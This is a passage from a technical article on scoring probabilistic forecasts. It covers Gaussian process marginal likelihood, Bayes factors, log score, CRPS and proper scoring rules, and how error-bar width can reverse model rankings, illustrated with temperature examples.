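By Bayes's theorem, the odds on B after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by this factor. The unit of the difference is the nat, and one nat is a ratio of about 2.72. Kass and Raftery suggest a verbal scale for twice the log of the Bayes factor. In nats, it is:

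| Difference in NLML | Bayes factor | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 3 to 5 | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Over 5 | Over 150 | Very strong |

In the opening table, kernel B's NLML is 7.7 nats lower than kernel A's, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2,200 in favor of kernel B. If the two kernels were equally plausible beforehand, one of the two models is true, and the analyst fixed the hyperparameters in advance, the probability of kernel B is now 99.95%.

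For a forecaster, these numbers are less impressive than they sound. Spread over 120 days, 7.7 nats is 0.064 nats per day, so kernel B gave each day's temperature a density about 7% higher on average. A small, consistent advantage becomes overwhelming evidence over enough observations, so the kernel with a much higher marginal likelihood can have a slightly higher MAE.

Kass and Raftery show that the Bayes factor is meaningful even if neither model is true, because its logarithm is the difference between the models' total predictive scores. But it compares only the candidate models. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, warns that if none of the candidates is very useful, a posterior probability close to one means only that a model is better than the others.

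### Rescaling the covariance

Multiplying the signal and noise variances by the same factor $c$ leaves the MAE unchanged but not the NLML. Every entry of $K_y$ is then $c$ times as large. This divides the quadratic form, which I will call $Q$, by $c$ and adds $n \log c$ to the log-determinant. The NLML changes by

$$\frac{Q}{2}\left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right) + \frac{n}{2}\log c$$

With $n = 100$ and $Q = 100$, setting $c = 4$ doubles the width of the error bars. The data-fit term falls by 37.5 and the log-determinant term rises by 69.3, so the NLML rises by 31.8 nats. Setting $c = 1/4$ halves the width of the error bars. The data-fit term rises by 150 and the log-determinant term falls by 69.3, so the NLML rises by 80.7 nats. Error bars that are too narrow by a factor of two therefore raise the NLML about two and a half times as much as error bars that are twice as wide as they should be.

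The NLML is lowest at $c = Q/n$, the average squared prediction error when each error is measured in units of its predicted standard deviation. If the errors are typically twice as large as predicted, $Q/n$ is about 4 and the best error bars are twice as wide as the predicted ones.

Leave-one-out cross-validation has a similar formula, but it predicts each observation from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Naslidnyk and colleagues compared the two in an example without noise, where the true function was smoother than their kernel assumed. The NLML gave a scale of 0.067 and leave-one-out gave 0.019. Error bar width is proportional to the square root of the scale, so the NLML error bars were about 1.9 times as wide, which Naslidnyk and colleagues judged unnecessarily wide. They also proved that, as the data become dense, leave-one-out can give well-calibrated error bars for a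 wider range of smooth functions than the NLML can, though their proof covers only the Brownian motion kernel.

Minimising the NLML over the overall scale always brings $Q$ to $n$, so the data-fit term is $n/2$ at the optimum whatever the kernel. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) state this as a proposition in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. The minimised NLMLs of two kernels on the same data can therefore differ only in the log-determinant.

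We can now split the negative log marginal likelihoods in the opening table into their three terms. If the optimiser reached the minimum, the data-fit term is 60 for both kernels and the constant is 110.3, which leaves log-determinant terms of 81.0 for kernel A and 73.3 for kernel B. The determinant is the product of the variances of the one-step predictions, so their typical (geometric mean) standard deviation is 1.96 °C for kernel A and 1.84 °C for kernel B.

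Ober and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their proposition. They were studying deep kernels, which pass the inputs through a neural network before computing covariances. They argued that the main way to lower the NLML is then to make the data points as strongly correlated as possible, even where they should not be. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best scale itself depends on how well the kernel fits. Substituting it into the log-determinant term gives

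$$\tfrac{n}{2}\log\frac{\hat Q}{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\hat K_y|$$

where $\hat K_y$ is the covariance matrix before rescaling and $\hat Q$ is its quadratic form. A poor fit raises $\hat Q$ and so raises the NLML.

The two-day example supports Wilson and colleagues on this point. With a correlation of 0.8, the best scale is 0.56 for data (1, 1) and 5 for data (1, −1). Rescaling brings the data-fit term to 1 in both cases, but the NLMLs are 1.74 and 3.94 because the larger scale increases the log-determinant. The algebra does not show whether a very flexible kernel will overcorrelate the data in practice, but Ober and colleagues observed this in their experiments.

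### Rescaling the target

Changing the units of the outputs also changes the NLML without changing the model's quality. Multiplying every output by $a$, and the covariance by $a^2$ to match, leaves the quadratic form the same but raises the log-determinant term by $n \log a$.

Converting the 120 temperature departures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies them by 1.8, which adds $120 \log 1.8 \approx 70.5$ nats to each kernel's negative log marginal likelihood. Kernel A would score 321.8 and kernel B 314.1, still a difference of 7.7 nats. But comparing kernel A in Celsius with kernel B in Fahrenheit would make A appear 63 nats better.

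Standardising the outputs has the same effect as changing the temperature units, but is easier to overlook. Many analysts divide the outputs by their standard deviation $s$ before fitting. If $s$ is 3 °C, the NLML for 120 days falls by 131.8 nats. Adding $n \log s$ converts the NLML back to the original units. If each run standardises its own training data, $s$ also varies between runs, and a 5% difference in $s$ changes the NLML by about 6 nats.

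Log-transformed outputs need a different correction, the sum of $\log y_i$ over the data. For 100 river flows with a geometric mean of 50, a model of the log flows has an NLML 391 nats lower than the equivalent model of the flows.

NLML values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable, because the NLML is a sum over observations. Ober and colleagues report the log marginal likelihood per data point, which removes most of the effect of size but not of units. The per-point NLML still tends to fall as a dataset grows, because the model predicts later observations from more data. NLML comparisons are therefore safe only between models evaluated on exactly the same outputs, on the same scale.

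### After fitting the hyperparameters

These predictive interpretations assume that the analyst chose the hyperparameters before seeing the data. After the usual NLML fitting, the first term in the sum still scores a prediction of the first day's temperature made without data from previous days, but the length-scale and variances behind that prediction now come from all 120 days. The reported minimum is therefore the score of forecasts made with a few settings chosen after the outcomes were known.

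Fitting hyperparameters lowers the NLML only slightly if there are few of them. Under standard large-sample theory, the gain averages about half a nat per fitted hyperparameter when the model is correct, so fitting three would lower the NLML by about 1.5 nats. At the other extreme, Ober and colleagues fitted a deep kernel with more than 5,000 network weights to 200 data points by maximising the marginal likelihood. The resulting curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly, while an ordinary squared exponential kernel gave a smooth fit.

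A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the hyperparameters and averages the marginal likelihood over them. Kass and Raftery's Bayes factors use this average rather than the maximum, so the 2,200 calculated for the opening table is not strictly a Bayes factor. Mattei acknowledges that choosing a prior from the data might be disconcerting, but regards it as an approximation to the full analysis, one that has worked well in problems such as linear regression.

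When two kernels have different numbers of hyperparameters, the Schwarz criterion gives a rough correction. It adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ nats per hyperparameter, or 2.4 nats for 120 observations. If kernel B were a rational quadratic, with one more hyperparameter than kernel A, its lead would shrink from 7.7 nats to 5.3, a ratio of about 200. Kass and Raftery caution that $n$ must be chosen carefully. Temperatures on successive days are correlated, so 120 days probably carry less information than 120 independent readings, and the appropriate correction may be smaller.

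## The held-out log score and the continuous ranked probability score

The NLML scores a model's forecast of its training data, but most forecasters are more interested in new data. The matching score for new data is the held-out log score: minus the log of the predictive density at an outcome the model did not train on, averaged over the test set. Another common name is the negative log predictive density (NLPD). Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, define the same quantity with the opposite sign. With lower scores better, it is

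$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid \text{training data})$$

If the prediction for $y_i$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$, each term has the same form as in the one-step version of the NLML:

$$\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2s_i^2} + \log s_i + 0.92$$

### Three quantities called NLL

Tables often have a column labelled "NLL", for negative log likelihood, with no indication of which data the model is predicting. At least three quantities go by that name, and an example shows how much they can differ. A Gaussian process has signal variance 0.9, noise variance 0.1 and a squared exponential kernel that gives readings on neighbouring days a correlation of 0.8. The training data are readings from two days, both 1 °C above average. The reading on the third day, which the model has not seen, is exactly average.

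| Quantity | What the model predicts | Value per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training likelihood at the fitted curve | Days 1 and 2, after seeing them | −0.22 |
| NLML | Days 1 and 2, before seeing them | 0.94 |
| Held-out log score | Day 3, after seeing days 1 and 2 | 1.22 |

The first row uses the fitted curve, which passes through 0.94 on both days, and the noise variance of 0.1. As with MAE on the training data, a model can lower this value by memorising the data, and the value then falls without limit as the noise variance shrinks. In a linear regression or a neural network, the equivalent is the density of the training data at the fitted weights.

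The NLML at fitted hyperparameters also involves training data and fitted numbers, but it still averages over all the functions the kernel allows.

Rios and Tobar fitted a plain and a warped Gaussian process to 40 of 203 quarterly interest rates on US Treasury bills, and reported MAE, mean squared error, NLPD and NLL side by side. Their formulas show what the last two columns contain. The NLL is the negative log density of the whole training vector given the hyperparameters, including the constant $\tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$, so it is the NLML. The NLPD uses the learned predictive densities on a test set and divides by the number of test points. It was 1.74 for the plain model and 1.42 for the warped one, so the warped model gave the held-out rates a density about 38% higher on average.

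If a paper gives no formula, the size of the number helps to distinguish a log score averaged over held-out points from an NLML summed over the training data. A Gaussian forecast with the right standard deviation $s$ has an expected log score of $\log s + 1.42$. In Rios and Tobar's abalone experiment, the plain Gaussian process had an RMSE of 2.158 years, which suggests a score of about 2.19, close to the reported NLPD of 2.287. An NLML summed over hundreds of abalone would be in the hundreds or more.

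The size check fails when software divides the NLML by the number of training points. A tutorial for GPyTorch, a software library for Gaussian processes, prints a final training loss of −0.070 for 100 training points and an NLPD of −0.21 for 51 test points. The first is a marginal likelihood and the second a held-out score, but the reader can tell them apart only by finding out which data each was computed on. *Chained Gaussian Processes* (2016) makes this easy by stating that it reports NLPD on held-out data under five-fold cross-validation and uses the training likelihood only to choose among several optimiser runs on each fold.

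### Standardised log loss

Like the NLML, the held-out log score depends on units. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 0.59 nats to the average. Rasmussen and Williams remove this dependence by subtracting the score of a trivial model that always predicts a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training data. The conversion adds 0.59 to both scores, so their difference stays the same. This difference, the mean standardised log loss, is about zero for a model only as good as the trivial one and negative for a better one.

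The name "standardised log loss" is not always reliable either. GPyTorch's tutorial cites Rasmussen and Williams for the measure, but describes only an average over separate test points, without subtracting the trivial forecaster's loss. Its data are a sine wave plus noise, with a variance of about 0.54, so the trivial forecaster would score about 1.11. Reading the tutorial's final value of −0.49 as the improvement over that forecaster would therefore understate the improvement by about 1.11 nats.

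### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule $S(P,y)$ gives a penalty for issuing the predictive distribution $P$ when the outcome is $y$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it proper if, for all distributions $P$ and $Q$ in the class under study,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[S(Q,Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[S(P,Y)]$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$. In words, if the outcomes really follow $Q$, no other forecast has a better expected score. A forecaster who believes $Q$ therefore has no reason to issue anything else. This extends the idea of a consistent scoring function from single numbers to whole distributions.

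Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the linear score, which is the predictive density at the outcome, with higher values better. If outcomes follow a standard Gaussian, a forecaster who issues that distribution gets an expected score of 0.28. A forecaster who issues a very narrow uniform distribution around zero gets about 0.40, because outcomes are densest there. The linear score therefore favors a forecast that greatly understates the uncertainty.

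Absolute error is proper but not strictly proper. If we score a predictive distribution by the distance from its median to the outcome, the true distribution does at least as well as any other, but so does every distribution with the same median.

The log score is strictly proper. If the true density is $q$ and the forecaster issues $p$, the expected cost of the mistake is

$$\int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy$$

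The expected log loss of a forecast density exceeds that of the true density by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. Subtracting a baseline, as in the standardised log loss, keeps the score proper because the baseline does not depend on the forecast. Dividing by a baseline can make the score improper, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the ratios meteorologists call skill scores are generally improper.

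A lower expected log score means that the predictions are closer to the data in this particular sense, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the model. Deshpande and colleagues simulated 100 points from a line with slope 1 and noise that grew with the input, then fitted a model with constant noise. The exact analysis gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. Artificially widening the uncertainty about the parameters improved the log score on 10,000 test points, because the extra width made up for the missing noise. The version with the best score had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero.

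### The NLML as a single joint forecast

An outcome can also be a vector. Before conditioning on any data, a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters has a joint Gaussian forecast for the 120 temperatures, with mean zero and covariance $K_y$. The log score of this forecast is minus the log of its density at the observed vector, which is the NLML.

Since the log score is strictly proper, the true covariance matrix has the lowest expected NLML. But that expectation averages over many possible 120-day records, and the analyst has only one, so a wrong kernel can still have the lowest NLML by chance.

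The argument no longer holds once the analyst has fitted the hyperparameters to all 120 days. The analyst can restore it by re-estimating the hyperparameters each day from the earlier days only and adding up the log scores of the resulting one-day forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1984 result by the statistician Philip Dawid that, for parametric models with a prior on the parameters, the ratio of this total to the log marginal likelihood approaches 1 as the number of observations grows.

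### Why the log score is local

The log score is local, which means it depends on the predictive distribution only through its density at the outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict tomorrow's high, which turns out to be 20 °C. The first spread the probability evenly between 19 and 21 °C. The second put half of it evenly between 19.5 and 20.5 °C and half evenly between 39.5 and 40.5 °C. Both densities at 20 °C are 0.5, so both forecasters score 0.69, although the second gave a 50% chance to a dangerous heatwave.

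Apart from scaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast, the log score is the only smooth proper score that depends only on the probability forecast for the outcome that occurred. Suppose there are three or more possible categories, and the penalty is $s(p_i)$ if category $i$ occurs and its forecast probability was $p_i$. If the true probabilities are $q_i$, the expected penalty is $\sum_i q_i s(p_i)$. For the true probabilities to be the best forecast, moving a little probability from one category to another cannot lower the expected penalty, so $q_i s'(q_i)$ must be equal for every category. This can hold for all possible $q$ only if $q\,s'(q)$ is a constant, and integrating gives $s(q) = -c\log q$, plus a constant.

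### No floor and no ceiling

MAE cannot go below zero, but the log score can fall forever. If a Gaussian forecast misses by exactly one stated standard deviation, its score is $\log s + 1.42$. Dividing both the miss and the standard deviation by ten lowers this by 2.30 nats each time:

| Miss and stated standard deviation (°C) | Log score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | −0.88 |
| 0.01 | −3.19 |
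| 0.001 | −5.49 |

This is reasonable if the forecasts are that precise, but it causes trouble when the data are rounded. Suppose a weather station records whole degrees. A forecaster can take 1% of the probability from a bell curve and divide it among 101 spikes, each a millionth of a degree wide, at every whole number from −50 to 50. The density on each spike is about 99, so the score is −4.6 or lower for any recorded temperature in that range. An honest forecaster with a standard deviation of 2 °C averages about 2.1. Making the spikes a million times narrower lowers the score by another 13.8 nats.

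Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting competition. Organisers can avoid it by scoring the probability of each recordable value, such as the chance of a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, instead of the density.

A single confident miss can also make the average log score arbitrarily bad. Suppose a model states a standard deviation of 0.1 °C on each of 30 test days, misses by 0.1 °C on 29 of them and by 2 °C on the other. The day with the 2 °C miss scores 198.6 and the average is 5.8, far worse than the honest forecaster's 2.1. Yet the model's MAE is 0.16 °C, against about 1.6 °C for the honest forecaster. The stated error bars were badly wrong on that one day, but most people would still prefer this model's forecasts, perhaps with wider error bars.

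### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares cumulative probabilities instead of densities. For any threshold $z$, a forecast gives a probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be at most $z$. Afterwards we know whether it was, which we can write as 1 or 0. The CRPS adds up the squared differences over all thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

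Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first expectation is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second measures the forecast's spread and offsets part of that distance. Without this offset, the forecaster would do best to put all the probability on the median. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

If the forecast is a single point $a$, every draw equals $a$, so the spread is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, $|a-y|$. The CRPS is also in the units of the outcome, so an analyst can compare a point forecaster directly with a probabilistic one.

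For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. Writing $z = (y-\mu)/s$, with lower scores better, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = s\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is 18 °C and the high is 20 °C. Three stated widths give:

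| Stated standard deviation (°C) | Absolute error (°C) | Log score | CRPS (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.23 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.61 | 1.48 |

All three forecasts have the same absolute error. The log score and the CRPS rank them in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps are very different. On the log score, the narrowest forecast is 6.1 nats worse than the best and the widest is 0.5 nats worse. On the CRPS, the gaps are about 0.5 and 0.3 °C. If the narrowest forecast were narrowed further towards a single point, its CRPS would rise towards a limit of 2 °C, but its log score would go to infinity.

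### Why proper scores can disagree

Both scores are strictly proper, so with enough data both will put the true distribution first. This does not settle the order of two wrong distributions. Suppose that highs really do follow a Gaussian with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and that two forecasters get the mean right but the width wrong by a factor of two:

| Stated standard deviation (°C) | Expected log score | Expected CRPS (°C) |
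| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (true) | 2.11 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 2.43 | 1.31 |

The overly wide forecast has the better log score and the overly narrow one has the better CRPS. More data would not change this, because both scores are already averages over infinitely many days.

The two scores can disagree because each proper score measures the distance between the forecast and the truth differently. The log score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio of the densities. The CRPS uses the integrated squared difference between the cumulative probabilities. Both distances are zero when the forecast matches the truth, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel say that this is unavoidable, so analysts should choose the score with their application in mind.

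Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead by running five versions of a weather model. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread of the five runs, so the raw spread was too small. They centred a Gaussian on the average of the runs, set its spread to a constant times the spread of the runs, and looked for the constant with the best average score. It was 2.41 for the log score and 1.62 for the CRPS. For the improper linear score it was 0.05, which gives almost a point forecast.

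Gneiting and Raftery attribute the large constant obtained with the log score to days when the five runs agreed closely and were all wrong. The constant has to be large to limit the penalty on those days. The 50% intervals contained half of the outcomes at a constant of 1.78, and the 90% intervals contained nine-tenths at 2.11, so the intervals were a little too narrow with the CRPS constant and a little too wide with the log-score constant.

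The choice of score also matters when fitting parameters. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that minimising the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than maximum likelihood. If the model can represent the true distribution, optimising any strictly proper score will recover it given enough data. Few models can, so the score used in fitting affects the error bars even with plenty of data.

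### Arguments for locality and for the CRPS

The main argument for locality is that we should judge a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, not by how it divided the rest among things that did not happen. Gneiting and Raftery quote a version of this from the statistician José Bernardo, who applied it to scientists' conclusions. They call it debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have long wanted scores that give credit for being close. In the heatwave example, a city that opened cooling centres because of the second forecast would not think the two forecasts were equally good. The CRPS gives them very different scores, 0.17 and 5.04 °C.

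The log score's insensitivity to distance matters less for an ordinary Gaussian process, because its predictive distributions have a single peak and their density falls steadily with distance from the mean. If two forecasts have the same stated width, the one whose mean is closer to the outcome always has the better log score. Gneiting and Raftery say that sensitivity to distance matters most for forecasts with several peaks.

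The CRPS also works for forecasts with no density, such as a set of five weather simulations or a rainfall forecast with a 60% chance of exactly zero, and a few bad days affect it much less than they affect the log score. But extreme misses sometimes deserve a heavy penalty. For a 2 °C miss, the CRPS is 1.72 °C if the stated standard deviation was 0.5 °C and 1.94 °C if it was 0.1 °C. The miss was very unlikely under the first forecast and practically impossible under the second. Someone designing flood defences would care a lot about that difference, and the log scores of 8.2 and 198.6 reflect it.

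Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, raise a different objection, which is that the outcomes that are harder to predict dominate an average CRPS. Suppose one outcome has a true standard deviation of 0.1 and another has 1, and a model states twice the true standard deviation for both. This adds 0.009 to the CRPS of the first and 0.092 to that of the second, but 0.32 nats to the log score of each. In a spatial model, isolated locations therefore count for more than locations with plenty of nearby data. MAE has the same property, and squared error has it more strongly.

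Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the average distance to the outcome by the forecast's own spread. With lower scores better, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

The scaled CRPS is proper, and an analyst can compute it from the same simulations as the CRPS. For the three forecasts of 18 °C above, with standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 5 °C, it gives 3.26, 1.44 and 1.63. It penalizes the narrow forecast relatively more than the CRPS does, but its penalty grows in proportion to the miss, while the log score's penalty grows with the square of the miss.

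Bolin and Wallin do not think equal weighting is always best. If the outcomes are disease cases per county, weighting every county equally gives each person in a small county more influence than each person in a large one. For temperature forecasts, the weighting will hardly matter if every forecast is for one day ahead, because the stated widths will be similar. If the test set mixes forecasts for tomorrow with forecasts for next week, the longer-range forecasts will have more influence on the average CRPS and the MAE.

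## How the width of the error bars can reverse a ranking

A model can have more accurate point forecasts than another and still have a worse held-out log score, because the log score also depends on the error bars. When every forecast is a Gaussian of the same width, a formula gives the exact point at which the ranking reverses.

### One width for every forecast

Suppose a model issues Gaussian forecasts that all have standard deviation $w$, and its root mean squared error on the test data is $s$. Its average log score is

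$$\frac{s^2}{2w^2} + \log w + 0.92$$

Let $r = s/w$, the actual error divided by the stated one. The error bars are too narrow if $r$ is above 1 and too wide if it is below 1. Substituting $w = s/r$ gives

$$1.42 + \log s + g(r), \qquad g(r) = \frac{r^2-1}{2} - \log r$$

The term $\log s$ depends only on accuracy, and the penalty $g(r)$ depends only on how well the width matches the accuracy. The penalty is zero at $r = 1$ and positive everywhere else. The formula holds for any distribution of errors, because a Gaussian log score depends on the errors only through their mean square.

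A model with error $s_1$ therefore loses to a less accurate rival with error $s_2$ exactly when

$$g(r_1) - g(r_2) > \log\frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

Here is a case where it loses:

| Model | RMSE $s$ | Stated width $w$ | $r$ | $\log s$ | $g(r)$ | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.42 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.81 | 2.00 |

Model B is 20% more accurate, which lowers its score by 0.22 nats, but its error bars are half as wide as they should be, which raises the score by 0.81 nats. Widening them to 0.8 would lower the score to 1.20 without changing the point forecasts.

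B keeps its lead only while $g(r)$ is below 0.22, which means error bars less than about 1.5 times too narrow or 1.75 times too wide. A smaller lead in accuracy leaves less room. If the rival's width is exactly right, the limits are:

| RMSE lower than rival's by | Most the bars can be too narrow | Most they can be too wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.10 times | 1.11 times |
| 5% | 1.23 times | 1.28 times |
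| 10% | 1.34 times | 1.44 times |
| 20% | 1.50 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% | 1.92 times | 3.13 times |

Close to $r = 1$ the penalty is about $(r-1)^2$, so error bars that are 10% off worsen the score about as much as a 1% higher RMSE. In the opening table, kernel A's MAE is 6% lower than kernel B's. If the two kernels' error distributions have the same shape and kernel B's error bars have the right width, kernel A would have the worse held-out log score if its error bars were more than about 1.26 times too narrow or 1.31 times too wide.

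When error bars are far from the right width, the penalty is much larger if they are too narrow than if they are too wide. The penalty is 10.4 nats per forecast for error bars five times too narrow and 1.1 nats for error bars five times too wide.

An analyst can remove most of this penalty by rescaling the widths with one number. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, a study of networks that predict energies and forces in materials, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) take the rescaling that minimises the NLML and apply it to held-out data. They multiply every predicted variance by the average squared error on a validation set, with each error first divided by its predicted standard deviation. With constant widths, this sets $w$ equal to the validation RMSE. The rescaling needs little data. With $n$ independent Gaussian errors, the fitted width is typically off by a fraction $1/\sqrt{2n}$,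 which adds a penalty of about $1/(2n)$ nats, or 0.01 nats for 50 validation points.

The correction works the same way when the widths differ between inputs. If $r^2$ is the same average computed on the test data, multiplying every width by $r$ lowers the test log score by exactly $g(r)$.

### A few large misses

When two models each have error bars of constant width and those widths are right, the log score ranks the models by RMSE. A few large errors can therefore still make its ranking differ from the MAE ranking.

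Suppose model A's errors over 100 days are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Model C's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 °C on 98 days, but it misses by 8 °C on the other two.

| Model | MAE (°C) | RMSE (°C) | Log score at best constant width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| C | 0.71 | 1.33 | 1.70 |

Model C has the lower MAE but the worse log score. Its best constant width, 1.33 °C, is a compromise between the 98 ordinary days, for which it is nearly twice as wide as necessary, and the two bad days. A width of 0.7 °C would worsen the average score to 2.36 nats, of which 1.31 would come from the two bad days.

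Changing the shape of model C's forecast distribution reverses the ranking again. Suppose model C keeps its point forecasts but puts 98% of its probability on a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C and 2% on one with a standard deviation of 8 °C. Its log score becomes 1.21, better than model A's. This mixture uses hindsight about the bad days, so a real forecaster would gain less, but it shows that model C scored worse than model A before because its forecast distribution was Gaussian.

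Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern when predicting how an object moves in a simulated robot-arm task. A network that forecast with a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, had an RMSE 22% higher than the best Gaussian network (0.00117 against 0.00096) but a better log score (−30.4 against −24.7, where lower is better). They conjecture that the t-distribution helps because it allows for uncertainty about the variance, so a badly estimated variance does less harm.

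### Widths that vary between inputs

A model can also get a better log score despite worse point forecasts if its error bars are wider where its errors tend to be larger. When the stated standard deviation is correct for every input, the expected log score is 1.42 plus the average of $\log s_i$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the error at input $i$. A constant-width model with the same errors gets 1.42 plus the log of the overall RMSE, which is at least as large.

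Suppose half the days are calm and half are stormy. Model D's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C on calm days and 2 °C on stormy days, but its error bars have the same width every day. Model E's errors are 20% larger on both kinds of day, and its error bars have the correct width for each.

| Model | MAE (°C) | Stated widths (°C) | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1.00 | 1.46 every day | 1.80 |
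| E | 1.20 | 0.6 calm, 2.4 stormy | 1.60 |

Model E would keep its lead until its errors were 46% larger than model D's. Model D is better for someone who needs only tomorrow's most likely temperature, while model E is probably better for deciding when to issue storm warnings. The best choice would be to combine model D's point forecasts with model E's ability to identify stormy days.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, built something close to this combination. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules and reported MAE and log score on test data. For one of the energies, labelled U₀, the results were:

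| Network | MAE | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant width | 5.64 | −2.85 |
| Learns mean and variance together | 5.89 | −2.93 |
| Same, with a different parametrisation | 5.96 | −2.98 |
| Constant-width network, with widths fitted afterwards | 5.64 | −3.46 |

The two networks that learned the mean and variance together had an MAE 4 to 6% higher than the constant-width network and a slightly better log score. The last row uses the same point forecasts as the first, so its improvement of 0.61 nats comes entirely from the predictive distribution around them. A constant-width Gaussian model would need an RMSE about 46% lower to gain as much. Part of the improvement may come from the shape of the predictive distribution, because the last method averages several Gaussians with the same mean and different widths.

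The widths can be scored separately from the accuracy. Schäfer and colleagues do this with the relative log-likelihood, which is 0% for a constant width equal to the test RMSE and 100% when every stated width equals the size of the actual error. They adopted it because the size of an ordinary log score depends mostly on RMSE, which makes methods hard to compare across datasets.

If the errors are independent Gaussians with the same variance, a perfect forecaster scores about 0%, because the inputs don't show which days will have large errors. A score of 100% would require knowing the size of each error in advance. Under the same assumption, model B from the first example scores about −127%.

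### Estimating the scale when the kernel is wrong

Rescaling a Gaussian process's covariance does not change its MAE, so two ways of estimating the scale can produce identical point forecasts but very different log scores.

Bachoc (2013), in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, compared the maximum likelihood estimate of the scale, which minimises the NLML, with the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate. Bachoc drew data from a Gaussian process with one correlation function, modelled them with another, and checked how close the predicted variance came to the actual expected squared error.

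When the model uses the true correlation function, the maximum likelihood and cross-validation estimates of the variance are both unbiased, but maximum likelihood is more precise. Its estimate has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, about 17% for 70 points, and no unbiased estimate can do better. The cross-validation estimate can be much noisier, and Bachoc constructs a case in which more data hardly improves it.

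When the correlation function is wrong, cross-validation usually does better than maximum likelihood. In simulations with five inputs and 70 randomly placed training points, the bias of both estimates grew as the model moved away from the truth, but it grew faster for maximum likelihood. With more data, the bias settled at a nonzero limit, which was lower for cross-validation.

Bachoc then tried both methods on the Ishigami function, a standard three-input test problem, with 100 training points and fixed length-scales. Turning his averages into the factor by which the error bars were typically too narrow or too wide gives:

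| Kernel | Mean squared error | Width off by, maximum likelihood | Width off by, cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, length-scale 1 | 2.01 | 1.28 times | 1.11 times |
| Squared exponential, 0.5 | 4.19 | 1.63 times | 1.19 times |
| Squared exponential, 0.31 | 2.03 | 1.08 times | 1.12 times |
| Squared exponential, one length-scale per input | 1.32 | 1.15 times | 1.16 times |

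Each row has only one mean squared error because the two methods make the same point forecasts. In the second row, where the length-scale suits the function badly, maximum likelihood's widths would lose between 0.18 and 0.34 nats per forecast, depending on whether they are too wide or too narrow, and cross-validation's would lose about 0.03. In the last two rows, the kernel suits the function better, and maximum likelihood does as well as cross-validation or slightly better.

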